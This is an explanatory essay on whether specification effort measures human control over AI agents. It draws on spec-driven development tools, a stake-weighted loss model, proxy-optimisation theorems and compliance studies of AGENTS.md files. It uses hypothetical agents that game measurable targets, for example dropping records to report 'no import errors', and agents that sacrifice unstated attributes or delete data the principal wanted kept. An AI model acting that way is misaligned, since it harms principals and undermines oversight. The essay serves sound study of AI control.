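# Does the effort of specifying a task measure human control over an AI agent?

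## The idea that specifying more means controlling more

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs programs, uses other services and makes choices, most of them without asking. The person or organisation that hands over the task is the principal. The specification is everything the principal states, before or during the work, about what they want, permit and forbid. Principals often assume that the more time and thought they put into the specification (their specification effort), the more control they have over the result.

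Suppose a company with a dozen employees asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new online system. The office manager who writes the instructions will probably name the files to export, specify the date format, ask for a summary report with one row per table, and set a deadline. These choices come to mind easily because she will be reading the report. Other choices may never occur to her, leaving them to the agent. If two entries for the same customer have different phone numbers, the agent has to choose which one to keep. It can carry over, archive or drop several hundred customers who have bought nothing in six years. It can delete the old database once the copy is complete, or leave it alone. It also has to set each employee's permissions in the new system, either letting everyone see payment histories or restricting them to the accountant.

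A wrong date format takes the company ten minutes to fix, while a deleted payment history may be gone for good. Deletion and access are consequential choices, meaning that their outcome matters greatly to the principal. If the specification leaves such a choice open, it is an implicit choice and the agent makes it, even if only by following its default, which is what it does when given no instructions.

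### The case for specifying

The assumption is easy to doubt if it means only that longer prompts work better. A stronger version starts from the premise, which is hard to deny, that the agent settles every choice in a task that the principal leaves open. Each sentence that fixes a choice therefore transfers it from the agent to the principal. Writing such sentences takes work, so control requires the work of specifying, and a principal who skips that work has given choices to the agent whether or not she noticed.

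Spec-driven development is a style of programming based on this reasoning. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) explains that developers write a structured description of the intended behaviour before an agent writes any code, then treat that description as the authority for both human and agent. It distinguishes three levels. Spec-first teams write the description for the task at hand, spec-anchored teams keep using it for maintenance, and spec-as-source teams edit only the description, never the code. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, uses the same three levels and calls code a "generated or verified secondary artifact".

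Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from the code-hosting company GitHub, is one of the best-known tools of this kind. It has more than 96,000 stars on GitHub, though stars are user bookmarks and indicate interest more than use. The work has four phases. First, the user describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification. Second, the user supplies technical constraints, and the agent uses them to write a plan. Third, the agent breaks the plan into small tasks. Fourth, it carries them out. Amazon's coding tool Kiro follows a similar process, with one file each for requirements, design and tasks.

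The makers of spec-driven development tools more or less state that specifying more means controlling more. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, someone who asks only for a photo-sharing feature may leave thousands of details open. The model has to fill these in itself, and some of its guesses will be wrong in ways that surface only late in the work. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) warns that if teams do not decide beforehand what they are building and why, the codebase becomes the specification by default. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* says that a vague prompt leads to code full of "undisclosed decisions made on your behalf". In its example, one requirement for a property-listing platform calls for the system to "remove" a record when its owner confirms deletion, and another calls for it to retain deleted records for audit.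 A developer or an agent that reads both has to guess whether the data should still exist.

The word "control" appears in this literature too. Yanchuleff's *From chat to specs* lists the ability to "stay in control of your project's direction" as a benefit of Kiro. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit Takes Off as Antidote to Piecemeal Vibe Coding* (2026) calls the specification in Spec Kit's model "the controlling artifact". Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) states the idea as an equation, "Spec quality = output quality".

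As evidence for this idea, Kiro's makers cite an experiment by Larbi and colleagues (2025), who took clear programming prompts and made them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The rate at which a model's first attempt passed the tests fell by 20 to 40 per cent. This is good evidence that clarity matters to correctness, but the experiment is weaker evidence about effort, because it did not measure how much extra work a principal would need to turn an ordinary prompt into a clear one. Microsoft, which promotes the toolkit, reports that one team cut the time for adding a new type of asset to its product from two or three weeks to a few days by writing down the recurring pattern once and documenting only the deviations for each new asset. The reported gain was in speed, and the team's specification effort per asset probably went down.

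The makers claim less than the slogans suggest. Microsoft advises teams to avoid specifying too much too early and to skip the full procedure for small changes. GitHub tells users that their job includes verifying what the agent produces at every phase, and Yanchuleff credits the pauses for review with keeping people in control. Those pauses are separate from the specification itself. A successful Spec Kit project has both a detailed specification and a person who stops the agent several times to review its work, so its success does not show which of the two was responsible. Böckeler, who tried the tools, raises the possibility of a "false sense of control".

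### What control requires

The makers do not define "control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that one can plausibly attain and that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. Under this definition, nobody is in control of winning a fair lottery, because no one can win it reliably, and humanity is not in control of the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. Achieving a goal reliably by chance alone does not count as control either.

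The paper also expresses the idea as a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably bring it about. A principal is in control of a particular goal if it has a system available for which f returns "yes". For the company, the written specification is one component of s, along with the agent, the two databases, the backups, and the office manager's own checking. If the agent has no permission to read the attachments in the old database, f returns "no" for the goal of moving them, however well she has described them.

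Since control excludes foregone conclusions, a practical test is whether the result would have been different had the principal wanted something else. Suppose the manager wants to keep the inactive customers, forgets to mention them, and finds afterwards that the agent kept them. If the agent keeps inactive customers by default, it would also have kept them had she wanted them gone, say for privacy reasons, and forgotten to mention it. She got what she wanted but did not control that choice. Conversely, Chin and colleagues allow that a principal with a sound system may be in control of a goal and still miss it on a given occasion.

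This test also exposes a gap in the argument for specifying. The agent settles whatever the principal leaves open, but its choice may still depend on what the principal wants. Suppose the agent finds the company's retention policy in a shared folder and follows it, or stops to ask. A different policy or answer would have led to a different set of records, so the company controls a choice that the manager's instructions did not mention. A lucky default and a well-informed inference can produce the same database, and only a change in what the principal wants would reveal the difference.

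Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system can fulfil human intentions and still erode human agency, which in their account requires people to be able to predict the outcomes of their actions and make changes to the world. They are concerned with superhuman systems that reshape what people want over the long term, and most of their argument has little bearing on a database transfer. But the concern about shaping wants still applies when an agent drafts the requirements and the manager approves them, because some of her stated wishes began as the agent's suggestions. A match between her wishes and the result is then weaker evidence of who controlled the work.

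Chin and colleagues argue that a principal needs four things to be in control. The first is the ability to set goals and to change them once work is under way. The manager may discover halfway through that the old database holds the dates on which customers agreed to receive marketing, and decide that these must be kept. Writing a specification helps with this requirement more than with the other three, because putting a wish into words can show that it was vague. But a specification cannot include what she learns after writing it, so she also needs a way to amend it that reaches the agent in time.

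She also needs a control loop, which is a cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the transfer, someone or something must notice that 9,000 records went in and 8,600 came out, decide whether the missing 400 matter, and be able to halt the job or restore them. An instruction to report counts after every batch helps with sensing, but it doesn't ensure that the reports are read or that there is a backup to restore from.

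Requisite variety, a term from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, means having enough different responses for the disturbances that arise. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. A specification written in advance covers only the situations its writer foresaw, and old databases contain many others, such as a customer whose name is a single letter or an address field in which someone typed a complaint. Some of the needed variety therefore has to come from the agent or from a principal it can consult. Adding rules can even reduce variety. Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment with a higher goal usually narrows what a subordinate can do. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control of a strategic goal may require giving up some control lower down. For example, if the manager orders the agent to copy every field unchanged, the agent cannot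 repair malformed addresses that the new system will reject.

Goal alignment, the last of the four, is the extent to which pursuing the smaller goals inside a task contributes to achieving the larger one. The goal "Finish with no import errors" is usually aligned with a good transfer, but an agent can also satisfy it by leaving out every record that would cause an error. Here the specification supplies the smaller goals, and their wording alone does not guarantee that pursuing them serves the company.

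None of this requires the principal to direct each step. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company, which sets routes and schedules and reliably gets its parcels delivered, while the drivers decide how to drive and unload the truck. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without controlling each sheep. In terms of the function above, a principal can control a goal without controlling one of its sub-goals, or control a sub-goal without controlling the goal. The manager could dictate the order in which the agent copies every table, see it follow her instructions exactly, and still end up with records that her sales staff cannot use. With a trial run and a reliable way to undo mistakes, she could also leave the method entirely to the agent and get exactly the customer list she wanted. The toolmakers' own advice leans towards specifying outcomes. According to Kiro, a good requirement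 describes what a system does and leaves open how it does it.

### From effort to outcome

For specification effort to measure control, it has to pass through three links, and all of them must hold.

The first runs from effort to text. Extra work has to produce instructions that settle consequential choices, but it can easily go into other details. An hour spent specifying the layout of the summary report doesn't settle what happens to the old database. The choice that matters may take only a few seconds. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes a function that searches requirements for ambiguities, unstated assumptions and missing cases, then gives the user questions with suggested answers to select. For the property platform, one such question is whether "remove the record" means deleting the data or only hiding it. The amount of text doesn't show how much effort the principal made, either.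 Swaminathan and Singh's *Introducing Kiro* shows the tool turning the single line "Add a review system for products" into user stories with detailed acceptance criteria. With the Quick Spec option, Kiro generates requirements, a design and a task list in one pass without requiring the user's approval, so a principal can have a long specification that she has neither written nor read.

The next step is from the text to the agent's behaviour. The manager may write that only the accountant should see payment histories, but the agent may overlook the line, misread it, or drop it when it conflicts with another instruction. Her effort then determined what the text says but not what the agent did. Compliance, meaning whether the agent does what an instruction asks, is therefore separate from the quality of the instruction. Even when the agent complies, a single run may not show whether she had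 control. If the agent would have restricted access anyway, her instruction changed nothing in that run, and whether she controlled the choice depends on whether the agent would also have followed the opposite instruction.

The last link is between the agent's behaviour and the results that the principal values, and it can fail even when the agent obeys. Suppose the manager's instruction is to merge all entries that share an e-mail address. The agent does so without error, and a married couple who use one address become one customer, with the husband's phone number and the wife's order history. The manager put effort into a precise instruction and the agent followed it, but she wanted one record per customer and wrongly expected this rule to produce that.

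## Calculating what a specification adds to control

A small model makes it possible to put numbers on the three links. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. A task contains a number of choices. Each choice i has a stake, w_i, which is what the principal loses if the agent settles that choice against her wishes. If she says nothing about the choice, the agent matches her wish with probability p_i. If she specifies it, the agent matches her wish with probability q_i. Specifying choice i therefore lowers her expected loss by

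w_i(q_i − p_i)

and the value of a whole specification is the sum of these terms over the choices it settles. Effort does not appear in the sum. It can matter only indirectly, by changing which choices the principal specifies or by raising q_i for a choice through a better instruction.

Both probabilities are averages over the wishes the principal might have had. If 60 in 100 managers in her position would want inactive customers kept, an agent that always keeps them has a p of 0.60, whatever this particular manager wants. Averaging is needed because Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions from control, and a single lucky match would otherwise count in full. It doesn't solve the problem entirely. If 95 in 100 managers would want the customers kept, the same agent scores 0.95, and an instruction appears to add almost nothing even though the agent ignores what anyone wants. Weighting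 the two wishes equally would put p at 0.50 and make it clear that the agent's default is rigid. Weighting wishes by how common they are suits a principal who wants to know her expected loss, while equal weighting is closer to measuring control in the strict sense.

The model depends on two assumptions. The loss from two errors is the sum of the losses each would cause alone, and the choices are independent, so specifying one does not change p and q for the others. Real tasks violate both assumptions. Wrongly deleting a database does little harm if the agent also kept a backup, and a rule for merging duplicates changes how many phone numbers are left to choose between.

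### Twenty choices

Suppose the database transfer involves 20 choices. Eighteen of them, such as date formats, column names and the layout of the summary report, have a stake of 1 each. The agent's defaults on these are good (p = 0.90), and instructions improve on them slightly (q = 0.95). The other two choices, whether to delete the old database and who may see payment histories, have a stake of 50 each. The agent's defaults on these are poor (p = 0.60), but it follows instructions about them as well as it does for the others (q = 0.95).

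| What the principal does | Loss on the 18 | Loss on the 2 | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifies nothing | 1.8 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| Specifies the 18 minor choices | 0.9 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| Specifies the 2 consequential choices | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Specifies all 20 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Specifies nothing, but catches and corrects 80% of errors in the 2 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

A manager who specifies the 18 minor choices writes nine times as many instructions as one who specifies the other two, but reduces her expected loss by only 0.9, compared with 35 for the second manager. Comparing the two documents by length, or by the hours spent on them, would wrongly rank the first manager above the second.

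In the last row, the manager specifies nothing. She checks what the agent did about deletion and access, notices four errors in five, and corrects them. She does far better than the manager with 18 instructions and slightly worse than the manager with two, whom she would match if she caught seven errors in eight. This row assumes that the errors are reversible, which for a deleted database means that a backup exists, and it leaves out the effort of checking. A manager who specifies the two choices and also catches 80 per cent of the remaining errors in them reduces the loss to 2.8.

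### When effort would track control

The example's numbers were chosen to separate effort from control, and other numbers would make them agree. If all 20 choices had a stake of 5, with p = 0.70 and q = 0.95, each instruction would be worth 1.25. The number of instructions would then exactly measure what the specification adds, and so would the hours spent if each instruction took the same time to write. Effort is a good measure to the extent that the choices have similar stakes and the agent is about equally likely to guess each one correctly.

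When stakes are unequal, more effort still means more control if the principal deals with the most valuable choices first. Each further instruction then lowers her expected loss, but by less and less. In the example, the first two instructions provide 35 of the 35.9 points available, and the next 18 provide the remaining 0.9. Control is therefore far from proportional to effort, even though it increases with every instruction.

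If she picks choices at random, each instruction is worth about 1.8 on average, so over many tasks the principals who put in more effort would have more control. On a single task, however, someone who specifies ten of the 20 choices at random has roughly a 24 per cent chance of covering both consequential ones and the same chance of covering neither. Effort could therefore correlate with control across a large group of principals and still be a poor measure of one principal's control over a single task.

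The manager can also put effort into a single instruction. Suppose her first draft of a rule about payment histories would lead the agent to match her wishes 70 per cent of the time, and an hour with the accountant produces a wording that raises this to 95 per cent. With a stake of 50, that hour adds 12.5 points. This is the strongest case for careful specification under the model, and it depends on her spending the hour on a choice with a large stake.

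Other changes to the numbers make specification look worse. If the agent's defaults on the two consequential choices were already right 94 per cent of the time, specifying both would be worth 1 point in total, about the same as specifying the 18 minor ones. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that choices are independent. If compliance falls as requirements multiply, adding the 18 minor instructions could lower q for the two consequential choices. A fall of nine-tenths of a percentage point, from 0.95 to 0.941, would cancel the gain from the 18 instructions. If q on the two fell to 0.90, a manager who specified all 20 choices would have an expected loss of 10.9, compared with 6.8 for one who specified only the two.

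### What happens to the attributes left out

So far, the agent has treated an unspecified choice the same way whatever else the principal asked for. An agent that works hard towards the goals it has been given may treat that choice differently depending on what those goals are. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an extreme case, in which pursuing the stated goals takes resources away from the unstated ones.

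In their model, the world has L attributes that matter to the principal, and she prefers more of each. A resource constraint forces trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The principal gives the agent an objective, or proxy, that includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. This proxy is the agent's only connection to what she wants. The agent then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy, which either reaches a maximum or rises without limit.

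Their first theorem says that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The gains might still outweigh the losses, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which they do not. Loosely, if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, the principal's utility ends below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for that level. This holds for every choice of J attributes and every method of optimising.

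Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, that nothing can fall below zero, and that the agent keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being. Total utility starts at 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, total utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four quantities are at 5. The proxy is then at 10 and can still rise, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement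 are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy is now at its maximum of 14.1, but total utility has also fallen to 14.1, which is below its starting value of 16.

On this account, mentioning three of four attributes does not secure three-quarters of the value. The theorem applies however small the omission, as long as the missing attribute matters and can fall far enough. Among the manager's 20 choices, strong pressure towards the 18 she specified could lower p for the two she left open. If p fell from 0.60 to 0.50 for those two, her expected loss would be 50.9, and she would have done better to write nothing.

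#### Changing the objective during the work

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider one way to prevent this, which is for the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but the agent must protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

Their other remedy lets the principal inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off. If the agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, it could do so before the first inspection, so the most the principal can guarantee herself is zero gain, by switching it off at once. She can do better if the agent is "efficient", meaning that it gives up an unmentioned attribute only to benefit a mentioned one. She should then put into the proxy the attributes whose increase would currently bring her the most utility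 per unit of resource. Within a region around the current state, any rise in the proxy then gives her more of what she wants. If she revises the proxy before the agent leaves that region, she keeps gaining until the most valuable attributes are equally worth improving.

In the numerical example, the specification should mention revenue and engagement at the start because they are scarce, but the agent should stop increasing them once all four attributes are at 5. A designer who stops the agent there ends with 20, while one who writes the same specification but lets the agent run ends with 14.1. The difference comes from the first designer inspecting the results and acting on them in time. The guarantee also requires the agent to change the world slowly relative to the intervals between inspections. This condition depends on the agent's speed and the principal's attention, and no wording of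 the objective can satisfy it.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a similar practice from the economics of contracts. In planned renegotiation, the parties deliberately sign an incomplete contract because they expect to know more later. Such a contract can be better than a more detailed one.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes an agent that pursues the stated objective to its limit and cares about nothing else. A present-day agent with a written task usually stops when the task appears to be done, and its training gives it habits that cover many things nobody mentioned. An agent asked to speed up a report is therefore unlikely to sacrifice unrelated things to do it. The theorem describes the direction of a pressure more than the size of any effect. It applies best where a specification sets a measurable target and the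 agent has many steps to pursue it, as with the instruction to finish with no import errors.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection to the theorem by Neth, who argues that an imperfect objective may mention every attribute and merely simplify how the attributes combine. The theorem doesn't cover that case. A principal could take comfort from this and aim to mention every attribute, if only briefly.

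Cross and colleagues go on to prove less reassuring results. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight on or make it turn. Of the four possible settings, people rate three at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which the trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees exactly on the first three but rates the crash at 1 will choose the crash if it has enough power to optimise. The paper proves that, in a finite world where people consider no outcome perfect, any error rate large enough to permit even one wrong rating also permits an objective this bad. The proof shows that such an objective is possible, but it doesn't give the probability that an ordinary incomplete instruction will produce one, which a designer would want to know when judging the risk.

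### What information can buy

The length of a specification does have one firm connection to control. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the designer's instructions as a k-bit message from which the agent builds its objective. If the agent learns about the designer's preferences only through that message, the objective can contain at most k bits of information about them. A designer with complicated preferences therefore cannot convey them all in a few words to an agent that knows nothing else about her.

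This is a respectable argument for writing more, and the paper extends it to argue that making a fixed objective safe for an extremely capable agent would take an impractically large amount of information. But the inequality holds in only one direction. A long message can carry a lot of information about what the principal wants, or almost none. If the manager is equally likely to want the old database kept or deleted, and payment histories open or restricted, two bits would settle both questions. Ten pages on the layout of the summary report would leave both open, despite containing many thousands of bits. In practice, the agent also already knows a good deal from its training and the company's files, so the manager has to send less.

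Information also has to come from the system itself. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller can gain by observing the thing it controls:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open(max) + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the state of the controller, which determines its action. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy when the controller's action depends on what it observes (closed-loop control). ΔH_open(max) is the largest fall that any single action could produce without observation (open-loop control). I(X;C) is the mutual information between system and controller, the number of bits the controller has gathered about the system's state. Each of these bits lets the controller reduce the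 system's entropy by at most one bit more than the best action without observation could.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, takes the maximum in ΔH_open(max) over every probability distribution that the initial state could have, as well as over every action. It includes the distributions because an observation narrows the range of possible states the controller acts on, and an action that achieves little across the full range may achieve more on the narrower one.

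Their simplest example has a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. The same setup fits the customer database if each record has two phone numbers, only one of them current, and the current one is equally likely to be in either slot. The agent can leave the numbers in place or swap them. If it follows a blind rule, such as "always leave them" or "always swap", the manager remains exactly as uncertain about which slot holds the current number as she was before, so ΔH_open(max) is zero. If the agent reads a reliable date stamp, it gathers one bit per record and swaps the numbers where necessary, so the current number always comes first. If the stamps are wrong in one record out of ten, the agent gathers only about 0.53 bits per record, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

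Other actions need no observation. "Turn off everyone's access to payment histories" produces the same final state whatever the permissions were before. Touchette and Lloyd note that in their example, an action that forced the system to 0 from either starting state would make information about that state unnecessary.

#### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A specification written in advance is like a blind action in that its author has not seen the states the agent will meet. This doesn't matter when one action is right in every case. When the right choice depends on facts in the database, somebody has to look at them, and more advance text cannot replace looking, however long it takes to write. The same is true of supervision. If the agent's report reads "transfer successful" whatever happened, the manager learns nothing about the records from it, and any correction she bases on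 it is as blind as an instruction she wrote the week before.

But a specification can tell the agent to gather information itself. The instruction "Keep the number with the later date stamp" is written in advance, yet it produces closed-loop behaviour, because the agent checks the date stamps and the manager's rule determines how it uses them. The bound therefore does not support a general preference for supervision over specification. It requires information about the system, but either the principal or the agent can collect it.

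The inequality is also a result about a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak because it guarantees only that some strategies satisfy it. An agent that takes hundreds of steps, learning from each, is far from the single-step case.

Bits also don't measure importance. The discussion of John Wentworth's post *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* gives the example of a channel that can carry a million bits but is guarded by a random 50-bit password. An agent that doesn't know the password can expect to get about a billionth of a bit through, while one that knows it can send the full million. Knowing 50 bits therefore increases the agent's influence by far more than 50 bits. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their limit applies to the reduction of entropy, which this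 example doesn't measure. Similarly, one short fact, such as which database is live, may matter more than everything else a principal could write down.

The largest gap is that a reduction in entropy shows that the outcome has become more certain, but not that it satisfies the principal. An agent that reads every date stamp correctly and always puts the outdated number first reduces entropy by the same one bit per record as an agent that does the job properly. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than limiting entropy, though they regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. They add that other applications may need other measures. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to general convex cost functions. Unlike entropy, a cost function can record which outcomes the principal dislikes.

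Measuring the information that passes from the principal's wishes to the agent's behaviour would not be enough to measure control either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that relabelling can leave mutual information unchanged while the rate of success drops to zero. For example, an agent might delete the old database whenever the manager asks it to keep it, and keep it whenever she asks for deletion. Her wish would completely determine the result, but she would never get what she wants. She could use this information by asking for the opposite, but only after comparing some results with her requests and noticing the pattern. The stake-weighted sum gives this agent a q of zero because it counts only results that match her wishes. Finding the real values of p and q requires changing the wish in an experiment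 and observing whether the result changes to match it.

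## Whether agents follow detailed instructions, and whether outcomes change

Programming offers some evidence about p and q because many developers publish both their standing instructions and the code that agents wrote under them. The instructions are in context files such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Researchers have asked whether agents follow these instructions and, separately, whether doing so improves the finished work.

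### From text to behaviour

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 distinct versions of context files from 268 public repositories. They also collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made while those versions were in effect.

To measure compliance, the researchers needed instructions that a program could check. They used a language model to extract 14,902 candidates from the prose and identify those that were explicit, described a concrete action, and would leave a trace in the committed files if followed. "Run the linter" (a program that checks code for style and likely errors) meets the first two criteria but not the third, because the committed files look the same whether or not the agent ran it. The model classified 6,552 instructions as meeting all three. That figure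 is probably too high, because one researcher checked a sample by hand and found that only 28 per cent qualified, compared with the model's 44 per cent.

A second model then wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction, each returning yes or no for whether a commit followed it. A script for a rule about naming methods, for instance, compares the method names in the changed files with the required pattern. The same model wrote ten test cases, each pairing an invented commit that obeyed the instruction with one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script only if it handled at least two cases correctly and another of the ten scripts largely agreed with it. This left them with scripts for 4,123 instructions. They ran each script only on commits that touched a relevant type of file, because a script that searches for violations will return yes wherever it has nothing to check. They got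 verdicts for 2,053 instructions, about one in seven of the original candidates.

The average compliance rate was 59.8 per cent, but few instructions had a rate near it. Agents followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions in every commit to which they applied, 37.3 per cent in none, and the other 8.3 per cent in some. This split arises partly because many instructions applied to few commits. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 540 had just one, so those could only have a rate of 0 or 100 per cent. But even among instructions with at least five applicable commits, agents followed 86.2 per cent either every time or never.

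Faulty scripts may explain some of the rest. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 checked for what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as a requirement, for instance by accepting only one particular filename. Such a script tends to fail every commit, so agents probably did follow some of the instructions in the "never" group. Other scripts mark commits as compliant by default, which inflates the "always" group. Voria and colleagues cannot say which error is larger. Both push verdicts towards the extremes, so the true split is probably less sharp than the published one.

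Compliance also varied by type of instruction. These are the six categories with at least 50 evaluated instructions, plus architecture and security:

| Type of instruction | Instructions evaluated | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
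| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Among the types of instruction, only the difference between implementation details and testing remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few applicable commits. The low figure for development process, which includes instructions on matters such as commit messages and branch names, is based on seven instructions if each must have at least five applicable commits. Copilot complied with 66.0 per cent of its instructions on average, Claude Code with 52.2 per cent and Codex with 51.2 per cent. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code also remained after that exclusion, but the files written for Copilot may have contained easier instructions.

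For a principal, the split matters more than the average. As Voria and colleagues point out, finding that an agent obeyed a few rules tells you little about whether it obeyed the others. The study also didn't test agents that never received the instructions. Its 59.8 per cent is a rough estimate of q, but without an estimate of p it doesn't show how much difference the instructions made.

### From behaviour to outcome

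In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared how four pairings of agent and model performed on the same programming tasks with and without a context file. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set based on past issues in popular projects, and used a language model to generate the context files. Another 138 tasks came from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own context files. For these, the researchers tested both the developers' files and generated ones. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

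The context files clearly changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. The text caused at least some of this difference, because agents used such tools more with a context file than without one on the same tasks. Some of the difference may also arise because projects that name a tool are better set up for it. With context files, agents also ran more tests and read more files.

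The two studies mostly measured different kinds of instruction, which may help explain why these results seem to conflict with the other study's finding that agents never followed 37.3 per cent of instructions. An instruction to use uv becomes relevant as soon as the agent has to run something, and it often leaves no trace in the committed files, so the scripts built by Voria and colleagues would have missed many such instructions. A principal therefore cannot apply a single compliance rate from either study to whatever instructions she writes.

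Files written by developers raised success rates by 2.4 percentage points on average, while generated files lowered them by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and about 2 points on the newer tasks. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files increased the cost of a task by 20 per cent on one set of tasks and 23 per cent on the other, and developers' files increased it by up to 19 per cent. The agents took more steps and, in the two models where the researchers measured it, used more reasoning tokens.

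Gloaguen and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the success rate and the length of the developers' files, which ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. But when they deleted all other documentation from the repositories, generated files raised success by 2.7 per cent on average, presumably because these files held information that the agent could no longer find elsewhere.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex with newer models in 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python projects. In a third of the runs the agent had no context file, in a third it had the full file in its prompt, and in the rest it could look up project documentation when it needed to. Claude Code solved 53.3, 55.6 and 55.6 per cent of its runs under these conditions, in that order, and Codex solved 58.8, 56.9 and 52.9 per cent. Khatri puts any effect on correctness below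 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. Those bounds describe this sample and do not prove that the effect is small in general. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would have a 43 per cent chance of missing a true effect of 30 points, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

#### Standing rules and the task itself

Khatri attributes the missing effect to agents' lack of skill, since a context file supplies only knowledge. In one of the four near-misses Khatri examined, the agent built the whole optimisation the task required but introduced a bug that no instruction would have prevented.

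Two of the other near-misses fit the explanation less well. In one, the tests required the software to refresh a login token proactively, but the agent's code retried after a failure. In the other, the agent applied a rule wrongly, and Khatri says "exact behavioral specification" was missing. A general guide to the project would not have settled either point, but one more sentence in the task description might have.

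A side experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues supports this reading. They had a language model rewrite the SWE-bench task descriptions to state precisely what the finished code should do. With no context file, the rewritten descriptions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0 to 70.8 per cent and that of Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, from 30.3 to 46.9 per cent. These gains are far larger than any from the context files, and they are consistent with Larbi and colleagues' finding that vaguer prompts led to more failures. However, the researchers had given the rewriting model the correct solution, though they told it not to give the solution away. A principal who doesn't yet know what a good solution looks like may be unable to write such a description, however long she spends on it.

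#### A disagreement about speed

Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that the files made agents more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with the higher costs. Voria and colleagues summarise the result: an AGENTS.md file was associated with a 28.6 per cent reduction in running time and a 16.6 per cent reduction in tokens. Lulla and colleagues speculate that the files save the agent from exploring a project by describing its structure. Gloaguen and colleagues tested a similar idea by counting the steps an agent took before it first opened a file that needed changing. Context files did not meaningfully reduce that number.

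Khatri suggests that the efficiency gain comes from the mechanics of putting text into a prompt. This is unconvincing, because a longer prompt should use more tokens and Lulla and colleagues found lower token use. Khatri also attributes part of the disagreement to the choice of agents, and describes the study by Gloaguen and colleagues as one of Claude-type agents. However, two of that study's four pairings used Codex.

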